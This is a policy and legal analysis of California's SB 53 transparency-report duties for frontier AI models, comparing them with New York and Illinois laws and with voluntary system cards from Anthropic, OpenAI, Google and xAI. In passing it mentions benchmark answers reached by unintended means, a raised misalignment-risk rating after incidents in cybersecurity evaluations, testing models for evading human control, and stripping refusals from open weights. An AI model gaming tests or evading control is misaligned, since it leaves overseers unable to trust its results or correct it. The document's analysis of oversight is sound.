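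Safeguards raise the same problem. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos relaxes some of these for vetted users. At launch, Anthropic had relaxed the biology safeguards and planned to relax the cybersecurity ones soon afterwards. It described both versions in one system card, so readers could see the arrangement. If a company published a report on a heavily guarded model and removed the filters a month later, a capability test would detect no change. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* partly addresses this by requiring the company to track noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in a Risk Report, but the company generally has to report them only in the next one.

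### How developers document minor releases

Developers document minor releases in very different ways. At one extreme, Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, although the version number had risen by only 0.1. The card reported material changes. The new model had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any that Anthropic had released, and the company raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, citing uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The evidence about a model's risks can therefore change even when the model does not, and a rule that requires a new report only when a model is modified would miss such changes.

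OpenAI has often used addenda, which are short supplements to an existing system card. It published one to the GPT-5 system card for the coding model GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, and another for GPT-5.1 that November. An addendum lets readers see what has changed without rereading the whole assessment, but the original assessment must still be valid for anything the addendum leaves out.

Some models have been released without a system card. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, it told the news site TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and would not get a separate system card. SB 53 was not yet law. Under SB 53, a developer can omit the report only if the model does not exceed the compute threshold or is a version of an existing frontier model without substantial changes.

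A system card's change log usually records corrections to the card rather than changes to the model, so a recent revision doesn't necessarily mean that the model has changed. In February 2026 Anthropic amended the Claude Opus 4.6 system card several times. It lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%, and it corrected the description of an earlier commitment from covering "all future models" above a certain capability to covering "all future frontier models". On 6 March Anthropic lowered a web-browsing score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 74.72% to 74.01% because an improved check had found nine more answers that the model reached by unintended means.

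A developer can also report changes to a model in a short summary. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 97.9% for political even-handedness when developers accessed it directly, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Summaries like this are easy to read and show the direction of change. To meet SB 53, however, a large developer's summary for a frontier model would also need to cover catastrophic risk.

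### A strict rule, a loose rule or a cumulative one

The strictest rule would require a report for every change to a model's weights, which would be simple and avoid arguments about the word "substantially". But a developer that updated a model every week would publish 52 reports a year, most of them nearly identical, and readers would have trouble finding the few that mattered. The rule could also delay safety fixes. If a company discovers that users can trick its model into giving weapons advice, it should be able to retrain the model without first preparing new summaries of every catastrophic risk.

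The burden of a new report depends on how much it has to contain. SB 53 sets no minimum length for the summaries, so an addendum of a page or two could cover a minor change if it included the basic facts and explained which earlier results still applied. Anthropic wants federal legislation to require updated system cards for substantially modified models too, while keeping transparency standards "flexible" and "lightweight".

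A loose rule saves effort but allows gradual change to go unreported. Suppose a developer requires a new report when a model's score on some measure of capability rises by 20%, and each update raises it by 5%. If the developer compares each update with the one before, it will never have to report, even though the score will be about 63% higher after ten updates. If it compares each update with the last full assessment instead, the fourth update will bring the gain to 22% and trigger a report, and the eighth will trigger another.

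The published tests partly take this approach. Anthropic compares a new release with the models whose risks it has already analysed. OpenAI checks every six months whether to update its reports under European law on its most capable models, counting changes since the last update. But Anthropic's baseline includes any public analysis of the relevant risks, so publishing a brief analysis with each small update could keep raising the baseline, and the total gain would never look significant. OpenAI will not consider an update necessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though customers may keep using the old one.

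A better cumulative trigger would measure change from the last full assessment, and only another full assessment would reset it. It would also need a time limit, such as six months, because benchmarks miss some changes. The capability threshold would have to be larger than the errors in the tests. A correction moved Sonnet 4.6's browsing score by 0.7 percentage points with no change to the model, so a threshold of half a point would be too small. Weakened safeguards would need a separate trigger, since a capability score would not reveal them. Developers could record all other changes in a dated log and install urgent fixes immediately.

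This would cost companies more than the loosest reading of SB 53 and much less than a report for every update. The act already lets a large developer write a cumulative test into its framework, and would then require the developer to follow it. But the act does not require developers to include such a test, and one that writes a vague test has less risk of violating it.

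## When the report must appear

SB 53 requires a developer to publish the transparency report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" a new or substantially modified frontier model. It requires no advance notice, so a developer can post the report at the moment it opens the model to customers. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) also reads the rule as a duty to publish by the time of deployment. New York will have the same deadline in the same wording, which IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* quotes. The original RAISE Act did not require a transparency report, Cooley notes, and the amended version copied California's requirement.

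The word "concurrently" is slightly ambiguous. A developer that opened a model in the morning and posted its report in the evening would comply only if the word means "on the same day". The deadline was summarised differently in two California Legislature analyses, as "before or at the time of" making a model available in one and "before deploying" in the other, but the enacted text overrides both. Even on a loose reading, that text is stricter than the voluntary practice it replaced, under which xAI could release Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (Fortune, 2025).

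### What counts as deploying a model

Under the text that AGORA reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available for a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A customer who chats with a model on a website is using it, and a company that builds it into an accounting program is combining it with other software. Making the model available is enough, so posting open weights counts as deployment even if nobody has downloaded them yet.

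Giving access to one outside customer also counts as deployment, because the definition has no exemption for access that is free, confidential or by invitation. Use by the company's own employees does not count, since the act lists deciding to deploy a model separately from deciding to use it extensively inside the company. Access by a sister company is harder to classify, because the act groups affiliates together when it measures revenue but does not define "third party".

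The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". Without this exception, a developer would have to publish its report before outside testers could produce any results to put in it. But the act does not specify whose purpose matters. A developer may invite companies to try a model to get their feedback, while the companies accept because they want to use it for their work.

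"Evaluating" is also a broad word, but a narrower reading fits the act better. The word appears next to "developing", which suggests testing that helps the developer improve or assess the model. If the everyday sense were enough, it would cover a bank using a free trial to decide whether to buy, and a developer could give free trials to thousands of companies without publishing anything. In a dispute, a court would probably look at what the outside companies did with the model, especially whether they relied on its output in their own business.

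### From outside testing to open weights

Suppose a developer sends a finished model to a government testing institute on 1 March, to 20 selected companies on 15 March and to paying beta customers on 1 April. It then opens the model to everyone on 1 May and posts the weights on 1 September.

The institute's access on 1 March falls within the exception, so no report is due. Whether one is due on 15 March depends on how the 20 companies use the model. If they run trial tasks and send the results back, the developer can still wait. If they use it on their own software or customer records, the developer has deployed it and owes the report that day. Access can also begin as a trial and turn into ordinary use a week later, and outsiders would be unlikely to notice the change.

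By 1 April the developer almost certainly owes a report, even if it calls the product a "beta". Payment is not part of the definition, but it is good evidence that customers want the model for their own purposes.

General release on 1 May probably does not require a second report if the developer has already published one and has not substantially modified the model since. The duty applies to deploying a "new" frontier model, and by then the model is no longer new. Its users may have grown from 20 companies to millions of people, and the original report may describe restrictions that no longer apply. The report must also state the model's release date, but the act does not define "release", so a developer publishing in March could arguably give either the March or the May date.

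The act has a more serious gap when the developer releases the weights on 1 September. Posting them is clearly deployment, but customers have used the same model since spring, so the developer could argue that its old report is still sufficient. That report may rely on filters and account bans that have no effect on a downloaded copy. A large frontier developer's framework must describe how the developer reviews its safeguards when it decides to deploy, but the act does not clearly require the developer to publish the result of a second review.

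### Staged releases in 2026

The table gives the main dates for three releases that test the rule. It leaves out access that was purely for testing.

| Model | First known outside access | Report | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March, customers | No separate card; one for GPT-5.4 Thinking appeared with the release | OpenAI's next card, for GPT-5.5, also covered the Pro version |
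| Claude Mythos Preview | By 26 March, early-access customers | 7 April | Corrections on 8 April, and reportedly on 14 April |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June, selected partners | 26 June, with a new card on 9 July | Passage added on 3 August; separate report on updated models in August |

Claude Mythos Preview is the hardest case. Nolan (2026) reported on 26 March that Anthropic, after accidentally exposing a draft announcement, had confirmed that "early access customers" were trying the model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to launch new 'Claude Mythos' model with advanced reasoning features* (2026), training had finished, which makes it harder to describe the customers' access as part of development. Anthropic published the system card on 7 April, 12 days after Nolan's report. The same day, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), which launched a programme to find and fix flaws in important software,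 Anthropic disclosed that many partners had been using the model "for several weeks".

Whether the card was late depends on what those partners were doing. The exception applied if they were mainly trying the model out and telling Anthropic how it performed, but if they were mainly searching their own systems for flaws, the model was already deployed. The card could be late only if the act covered the model, and Kaplan's December statement does not establish whether Mythos Preview passed the compute threshold.

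From 7 April the access was much more clearly deployment. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the programme and set a price of $125 per million output tokens for further use. At that price the credits would buy up to 800 billion output tokens, far more than an evaluation would normally need. Access on Amazon's cloud platform was limited to an approved list of organisations (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)*, 2026), but the statutory definition makes no exception for such lists.

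Anthropic said in the system card that Mythos Preview was the first model for which it had published a card without making the model generally available. It said it considered documentation important "despite the lack of general access". If SB 53 covered the model, Anthropic had to publish even without general access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations would join the roughly 50 initial partners. On the reading above, that expansion needed no new report.

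OpenAI avoided the problem with GPT-5.6 by publishing on the first day of partner access. According to the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), OpenAI had shown the US government its plans and the models' capabilities before the launch, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI released the models generally 13 days later and published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) with them. Its summary reported that the cyber safeguards on Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and that users could retry blocked prompts on a less capable model. The preview card's summary had mentioned neither point. In August OpenAI published a separate report on updated GPT-5.6 models in ChatGPT.

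Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI collected feedback "on real use cases" from nearly 200 early-access partners. Collecting feedback suggests that the partners were evaluating the model, but the real use cases suggest that it was already deployed, so the label "early access" does not settle whether a report was due before they started using it.

GPT-5.4 Pro is the closest candidate for a missing report. The forum post *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (Mahajan and a co-author, 2026) pointed out that the system card covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking, although Pro was probably the best model in the world for several tasks relevant to catastrophic risk. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* shows that OpenAI also sold Pro to software developers as a separately named model. But a commenter replied that Pro models probably use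 the same weights as Thinking models and just generate several lines of reasoning and select the best, and the authors amended their post to accept this.

If the commenter was right, Pro was not a new model, nor a modified one on the narrow reading of "modified", so the law required no separate report. The extra computing when the product is used can still make it more dangerous. OpenAI addressed this in the GPT-5.5 card by treating the base model's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro and testing Pro separately in some areas.

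The best-known complaints under SB 53 concern content rather than lateness. Fortune reported that OpenAI released its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex with the model in February, and that the dispute was over safeguards. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra lacked risk assessments that OpenAI's own framework required (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Missing content can also make a report late, because the act sets the same deadline for a large developer's risk summaries as for the basic facts. A required summary added a month after deployment would miss that deadline.

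### The dispute over lead time

A report published on release day gives outsiders no time to act on it before the model is released. The Mythos Preview card is about 245 pages long, so a careful reader would need more than a day to read it, and longer to repeat even a few of its tests. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want to be confident that a model has been appropriately tested for safety before they allow it to be deployed. But SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a release, so earlier publication in California would help only people who could use the time to prepare or to persuade the developer to change its plans.

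The timing of the report matters most for models released with open weights. If a researcher finds a week after release that a hosted model gives useful weapons advice, the developer can add a filter or withdraw the model for everyone. The developer cannot recall open weights that thousands of people have already copied, and those people can remove the model's trained refusals. A report published alongside the weights can therefore warn people about a danger, but too late to prevent it.

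Defenders may need access to the model more than they need a report about it. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* says the programme gives defenders "a head start", and the programmer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, judged the restriction necessary. A software company can use a powerful model to find and fix flaws in its own software before attackers get a similar model. The company can learn from a report that such a model exists, but not where those flaws are.

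A compulsory wait would delay useful products, including ones that improve security. OpenAI argues in the GPT-5.6 card that broad access lets defenders strengthen their systems, and that this opportunity may narrow as models get better at attacking. A wait would also help competitors, who could learn from the public report what to aim for. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a rival could match a model's capability with about 14% less computing after 30 days.

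Leaks and outdated results are weaker objections. Launch plans can leak even when no law requires developers to share them, as Anthropic's accidental disclosure shows. Advance notice would give more people access to sensitive results, but SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security. Test results go out of date when a developer keeps adjusting a model and its safeguards, as the two GPT-5.6 cards illustrate, but the developer could publish a short list of changes on release day.

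### Four ways to set the timing

The current rule, same-day publication, takes little work to check once outsiders know when access began. It works tolerably well for hosted models because the developer can respond to what readers find. But outsiders can be slow to find problems. Mahajan and a co-author noticed a large jump in GPT-5.2 Pro's biology score only because they had run the test on it by mistake, at a cost of $6,000. They proposed that a team of one to three people stand ready to run a set of existing tests on every major model released without a substantial system card.

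A fixed notice period would give everyone the same amount of time to prepare. The GPT-5.6 preview accidentally provided something like this, with 13 days between the first card and general release. In that time, thezvi reviewed the card in *GPT-5.6* and noted that it lacked much of what Anthropic's cards contain. But a notice period tied to SB 53's definition of "deploy" would also delay most partner previews, because they usually count as deployments. A 30-day rule would have delayed defenders' early access to GPT-5.6 as well as its general release. The notice period should instead run before general release or the release of weights.

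Under a third approach, the developer would notify a government confidentially. This can change a release even when no statute gives officials a veto, as when OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 after the government asked. Confidentiality protects commercial plans and lets the developer share more detail about dangerous capabilities. But the public cannot judge whether officials asked the right questions, and it learned of the GPT-5.6 request only because OpenAI disclosed it. California's Office of Emergency Services already receives confidential summaries about internally used models, so the state could extend that channel to planned releases. The office would need staff who could assess a technical report within days.

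Later updates can correct mistakes and add new findings. The day after publishing the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic removed a quotation that came from a different model and corrected its account of an outside group's findings. A wiki page by jc-aiwiki lists further corrections made on 14 April. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June and corrected it two days later. On 24 April, the GPT-5.5 card gained a section on safeguards for software developers' access, according to NeuronFeed.

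SB 53 does not expressly require such corrections or a log of them, although the JD Supra compliance guide advises developers to keep a public version history. Outsiders can also keep a history of changes. ConductAtlas (2026), for example, recorded an edit to the GPT-5.5 card on 11 August that only replaced a link to another article. A dated log from the developer would spare readers from working out which edits matter.

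These approaches can be combined. Same-day reports with a compulsory change log would suit most hosted models, and confidential notice could apply only to models that reach a developer's highest risk level. For open weights, a developer could first offer the model as a hosted service, publish its report that day, and release the weights 30 days later. Customers would not have to wait for the product, and outsiders could test it while the developer could still reconsider releasing the weights. Tests of a hosted model do not show what people could do by retraining it, but the developer could give a few testers the weights during that month, since SB 53 does not treat access for evaluation as deployment. This arrangement would be more expensive for a small company without the computers to host a large model, because it might need to pay a cloud provider to run the model for the month.

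## What the report must contain

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report its website, a way for people to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output modalities, intended uses and generally applicable restrictions. A large frontier developer must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments it made under its frontier AI framework, the results, the extent to which third-party evaluators took part, and other steps it took to follow the framework for that model.

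### Contact details, date, languages and outputs

The developer's website address is the least informative item, since the developer must publish the report on that site anyway. It mainly helps someone who finds a copy elsewhere check where it came from.

The contact mechanism must work for "a natural person", a human being rather than a company. A user who finds that a model gives weapons advice needs somewhere to report it. An email address or a web form would be enough, because the act does not require the developer to reply or to pass safety reports to staff who can act on them. A footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026), a system card for new models in ChatGPT, directs people who need help to a chat icon on the company's support site.

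Outsiders can use the release date to check whether the report appeared on time, but only if the date includes the day. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, which summarises the company's system cards, gives only a month for recent models, such as "September 2026" for Claude Opus 5.5. If a developer released a model on 3 September and published its report on the 20th, a reader who knew only the month could not tell that the report was late.

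The list of languages matters for safety as well as convenience, because a model may refuse dangerous requests less reliably in a language its developer never tested. The act does not define "supported", and a bare list would satisfy it. OpenAI's footnote links to a help page about ChatGPT's language setting. That page describes the product rather than the model, and a model can often answer in languages that a product's menus do not offer.

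Output modalities are the forms in which a model responds, such as text, images or audio. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), a model card, lists text as the only output, although the model also accepts images, audio and video. SB 53 does not require the report to list inputs, but a model that can interpret a photograph of laboratory equipment may give more useful help with an experiment. Text output can also include commands for other software to carry out, which is how a model operates a computer. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 83% on a test of this ability. A report could therefore accurately list only "text" for a model that can send emails and delete files.

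### Intended uses and restrictions

The report should state the model's intended uses, meaning what the developer expects people to do with it, and the restrictions on what customers may do with it. Readers can also use this information to judge the developer's tests. If a developer intends a model to work unattended for weeks, tests of short conversations are weak evidence that it is safe.

The report only has to include "generally applicable" restrictions, so a developer can leave out a term in one customer's contract, and probably also limits that apply only to certain users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discloses that OpenAI trained the model to be able to refuse a wider range of requests from users the company flags as potentially high-risk. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to list that as a restriction.

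The cards for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.6 Flash fill in these items differently, although it is unclear whether either model passed the compute threshold. In a footnote, OpenAI gives the intended use of GPT-5.6 as use "in accordance with" its Usage Policies, Service Terms and Terms of Use, without naming a purpose. In effect, OpenAI intends every use that its policies allow, and customers have to read them to find out what is prohibited.

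Google DeepMind lists "agentic workflows, coding tasks, and multi-week enterprise processes" as uses. But an agentic workflow is any job in which the model takes a series of actions by itself, so the phrase describes how the model works and could apply to almost any purpose. The card introduces these uses with "some use cases include", so the list may leave out other intended uses.

Google's restrictions are harder to find than OpenAI's. For acceptable usage, the Gemini 3.6 Flash card refers readers to the card for Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash*. That card refers them to the *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card*, which refers them to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025). A customer must open at least four documents, the last of which was published before SB 53 took effect. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* covers a stronger model, which it recommends for applications that need "advanced coding"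 or "algorithmic development". It also refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for acceptable usage.

Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide which emergency patients doctors should see first. Nothing in Google's list rules this out, and the hospital could reasonably call it an agentic workflow. OpenAI's card does not rule it out either. The card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 54.0 on a test of clinical work, up from 38.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant. This score does not show whether OpenAI considers the model suitable for triage, though the hospital might take it as a sign that OpenAI expects medical use. Neither document is specific enough for a customer to work out what falls outside the intended uses, though OpenAI's at least links directly to the rules.

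Anthropic's summaries describe Claude Haiku 5.5 as "built for high-volume work like summarization, subagents, and browser use" and refer readers to the company's Usage Policy for acceptable uses. Customers can't learn from the summaries which jobs Anthropic would advise against giving the model.

A link to the developer's policy probably does not satisfy SB 53 on its own, because the law requires a report "containing" the restrictions. A developer could argue that the link makes the policy part of the report, and that copying out a long policy for every model would help nobody. But if the developer later changes the policy, the link will lead readers to restrictions that did not apply at release. A short summary and a link to a dated copy of the policy would avoid this.

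Developers can fairly object to listing every use, since the law covers only models "designed for generality of output". In the GPT-6 Astra card, for example, OpenAI described its always-on agents, called dots, as "built to handle everything". But developers can still name the uses they have not tested or advise against. One sentence warning customers not to rely on the model for medical triage would answer the hospital's question.

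SB 53 does not require such a sentence, and its ban on misleading statements does not cover claims about which jobs a model is suitable for.

### What a large developer adds

The first summary identifies the dangers the developer looked for. It only has to cover assessments done under the developer's own framework, so the developer can leave out tests it ran for other reasons. The second summary gives the results, and a statement that the model stayed below every threshold would probably be enough.

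The third summary describes any use of outside evaluators. A developer may report that it used none, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its approach to using third parties but not to use them for each release. The fourth covers the other steps the developer took under its framework, such as adding safeguards, securing the weights or having a senior official approve the release. Readers can compare this summary with the framework to see whether the developer has accounted for each step it promised.

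### A specimen report

Bracken Labs is an invented company that has trained an invented frontier model, Bracken 1. If its revenue is below $500 million, this report would probably comply once the company filled in the two addresses:

- Website: (address of the company's home page)
- Contact: (support email address)
- Release date: 12 January 2027
- Languages: English and Spanish
- Output: text
- Intended uses: general help with writing, research and programming
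- Restrictions: users may not break the law or use the model to harm others

An employee could write it in a few minutes. If the company were a large frontier developer, it would have to add something like this:

- Assessments: As its framework requires, Bracken Labs tested whether the model could help people make chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or evade human control.
- Results: The model stayed below the thresholds for weapons and loss of control. It reached the lower of two thresholds for cyberattacks, so Bracken Labs added a filter that blocks requests to attack computer systems.
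- Third-party evaluators: One outside company spent five days trying to get past the filter. No outsider took part in the other assessments.
- Other steps: The chief safety officer reviewed the results and approved the release on 8 January. Bracken Labs stores the model's weights under the security rules in its framework.
- Redaction: Bracken Labs removed one sentence from the results. It named software flaws that the model had found and that the software's makers have not yet fixed.

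The longer version would probably comply too, if it were true and the framework required nothing more. It includes no test names or scores, and it omits whether the outside company got past the filter. The act requires the "extent" of outsiders' involvement, which Bracken Labs has given, but does not separately require their findings.

### Redactions

A developer may redact a report only where this is necessary for one of five purposes: to protect its trade secrets, its own security, public safety or US national security, or to comply with federal or state law. These purposes do not seem to include keeping other business information confidential. The Illinois act, which has the same five grounds, supports this reading. It lets a company impose security rules on its auditor to protect "confidential business information", but does not use that phrase in its grounds for redaction.

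The developer decides whether a ground applies and does not have to send the full text to the state. But the published version must describe the character of each redaction and justify it. "Removed for security reasons" partly justifies a redaction but doesn't describe what is missing. Bracken Labs' note describes and justifies its redaction without revealing the flaws. The developer can be vaguer if a fuller description would expose the secret, because the duty applies only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction".

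The developer must also keep the unredacted information for five years, so that it still exists if the Attorney General challenges the redaction in court. The act does not specify when the five years begin. If they run from publication, Bracken Labs could destroy the sentence it removed in January 2032, even if customers were still using the model. Illinois has a safer rule for its audit reports, which a large developer must keep in full while a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

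The redaction rule's main weakness is that it does not cover omissions. If Bracken Labs had never put the sentence about software flaws in its report, it would have had nothing to redact, explain or keep. Every summary leaves things out, so a large developer will rarely need to redact one. The ban on misleading statements provides some protection, since leaving out a bad result could make a statement about catastrophic risk misleading.

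### Release duties in the three states

The table compares the enacted California text with those published by the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for the report | Before or at deployment | Same | Same |
| Every frontier developer | Seven basic facts | Same seven | Same seven |
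| Large frontier developer | Four summaries | Same four | Same four, in a machine-readable format |
| Access that does not count as deployment | Mainly for developing or evaluating the model | Same | Mainly for researching, developing or evaluating it |
| Redaction | Five grounds; describe, justify, keep for five years | Same | Same, but auditors can see the full text from 2028 |
| Separate statement to the state | None | Large developers, renewed every two years | Large developers, renewed every year |
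| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

None of the three laws requires a developer to send the transparency report to the state. A company can publish one report for all three, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* advises developers to start from the material they prepared for California or New York. New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts accredited New York universities engaged in academic AI research.

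The law firm summary *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) could mislead developers about when Illinois's transparency report duty starts. It lists the reports among duties under the date 1 January 2028, but in the enacted text that date applies only to the framework and the audits.

Illinois's main addition at release is that the report must be in a machine-readable format, a requirement the law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms is absent from the other two laws. The stated purpose is "to facilitate verification of model claims", but the act does not define the format. An ordinary web page might qualify, since software can extract its text, but a scanned image of a printed page probably would not. A data file with separate fields for each test, threshold and result would be much more useful, especially if every developer used the same fields, but Illinois does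 not require this. Readers could verify a claim that a model "stayed below the threshold" only if the file included the scores behind it.

Illinois also narrows the reporting requirement slightly by adding "researching" to the kinds of access that do not count as deployment. Under its law, a developer can give a model to outside scientists for research on the model itself without first publishing a report. In California and New York, the developer would have to argue that such research was a form of evaluation.

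### The disclosure statements in New York and Illinois

From January 2027, a large frontier developer will also need a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Without one, it may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement identifies the company and contains no information about a model's abilities or risks. It must give:

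- the developer's name and every name under which it does business;
- the addresses of its headquarters and its New York offices;
- its major owners, meaning anyone with at least 5% of a private company or 50% of a publicly traded one, and for a private company also anyone who held 5% in the previous five years;
- three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for answering government inquiries.

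The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the model's ownership or the information changes materially. Releasing another model does not by itself require a new filing. Large developers must also share the cost of running the office. After a hearing, the office can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file or to correct false information. A year's delay would cost $365,000, less than 0.1% of any large developer's revenue, though other penalties under the act may also apply.

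The statement is useful to the public mainly because the office must publish a list of the companies that have filed. California has no such register, so New York's list will show for the first time which companies accept that they are large frontier developers, but not which of their models passed the compute threshold. Illinois requires a nearly identical statement, renewed yearly, and its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security will publish a similar list.

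New York could expand what developers have to publish without passing another law. As *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* notes, the act lets the new office make rules and consider additional publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could require developers to publish a model's training compute or the uses they have not tested. In California, the legislature would have to amend SB 53, because it gives no state agency a comparable power over the contents of the report.

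## How the statutory report differs from voluntary model cards and system cards

Developers published model cards and system cards voluntarily for years before SB 53, and the act lets them use such cards to comply. In practice, the statutory report is often a few passages inside a much longer voluntary card. The main difference is that developers of covered models must now publish a report.

### Model cards, system cards and the pledges to publish them

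Margaret Mitchell and eight colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card in a 2019 paper, *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted developers to attach a short document to each trained model, listing the model's intended uses and its accuracy for different groups of people. A smile detector might work badly on older faces, for example, and an average score would hide the problem.

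System cards came later and describe a model together with its filters, access rules and other parts of the product. OpenAI published an early one for its image generator DALL·E 2 in 2022. Its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, included tests of whether the model could help people make dangerous chemicals. Companies now use "model card" and "system card" interchangeably. For example, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) refers to itself as "this model card" in its introduction.

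In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, promised the White House that they would report publicly on the capabilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, this time including xAI, promised to be open about how they manage severe risks. Neither pledge set a deadline for a report or a penalty for failing to publish one.

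### The lapses of 2025

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made to the US government and at the 2024 summit. Google published a card in April, and a spokesperson said a more complete report would come "once per model family". Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on 9 May, scheduled that report for after the 2.5 series became generally available. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune worried that Google might stop publishing separate results for versions fine-tuned for coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original model.

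Two other releases that April drew complaints. OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Meta published one for Llama 4, but it was about as short as Google's, and safety experts criticised it too.

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July with no card. The company said it had evaluated the model internally but gave no details, according to Fortune. A card did follow. The last update to xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) is dated 20 August, six weeks after the release.

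None of these explanations would be enough under SB 53 for a new model above the compute threshold. A developer must publish a report for a preview if customers can use it, and a single report for a model family does not cover a later version that is substantially modified. OpenAI's claim about GPT-4.1 would now depend on how many operations were used to train the model. xAI would have had to summarise, by release day, any internal evaluations it had made under its framework.

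### What changes when the report is compulsory

| | Voluntary card | Transparency report under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | Any developer that chooses to | Every frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Minimum content | None | Seven basic facts, plus four summaries from large developers |
| Timing | Whenever the developer likes | By the time of deployment |
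| Bad results | The developer can leave them out | A large developer must summarise the results of assessments under its framework |
| Consequences | Criticism, and general laws against deceptive claims | The same, plus civil penalties for large developers |

Suppose a developer runs ten tests of whether a model can help with a cyberattack, and three give worrying results. In a voluntary card, it could publish only the seven reassuring results. If its framework calls for all ten tests, SB 53 requires a summary that takes account of the other three. But the developer decides which tests the framework calls for, and a single general sentence might cover all ten.

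The size of a penalty depends on how severe the violation is, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency Practices*.

The act's ban on misleading statements also applies to the optional parts of a card. It covers anything a frontier developer states about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, wherever the statement appears. If a large developer adds 30 voluntary pages on biological weapons to the required summary, it can be penalized for a misleading claim on any of those pages, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. A misleading claim about the model's coding scores would not normally violate the ban.

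### How a system card satisfies the act

In the text that AGORA reproduces, SB 53 treats a developer as complying if it publishes the required information "as part of a larger document, including a system card or model card". This clause applies separately to the basic facts and to the risk summaries, so a card can satisfy one requirement and fail the other. A company that regularly publishes cards must still include each required item.

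The natural reading of the clause is that it deals only with the form of the report. But the deadline is in the same paragraphs as the list of contents, so a developer that published the information in a system card a month late could argue that, read literally, the clause still treats it as complying with the whole paragraph. A court would probably reject this argument, because the deadline would then bind only developers that publish a separate report.

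The next clause encourages, but does not require, developers to match or exceed "industry best practices" in these disclosures. The act does not define those practices and sets no penalty for ignoring them.

A large developer can still make a voluntary practice binding by writing it into its framework, which the act requires it to follow. OpenAI states in its Frontier Governance Framework that it publishes details of its risk assessments "in system cards or in other reporting when a model launches". If OpenAI launched a covered model with only a bare summary, it would arguably break its framework and therefore the act, even though the summary met the legal minimum. OpenAI could later remove the commitment, but it would have to justify the change if it were material.

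### Finding the legal report inside a card

Anthropic's voluntary card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 goes far beyond the legal minimum, whereas the specimen report for the invented Bracken Labs needed only a dozen short entries. The card's statements about languages, outputs, the usage policy and contacting the company take up parts of two pages near the front. About 45 pages then cover the cyber tests and the tests under Anthropic's scaling policy, which supply much of what the risk summaries need. Another 67 pages cover the model's welfare and general capabilities, almost none of which SB 53 requires.

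In the card's introduction, Anthropic does not label any part of the document as the transparency report. It says its Frontier Compliance Framework covers "models that fall under applicable regulatory regimes", including California's, but does not say there whether this model is one of them.

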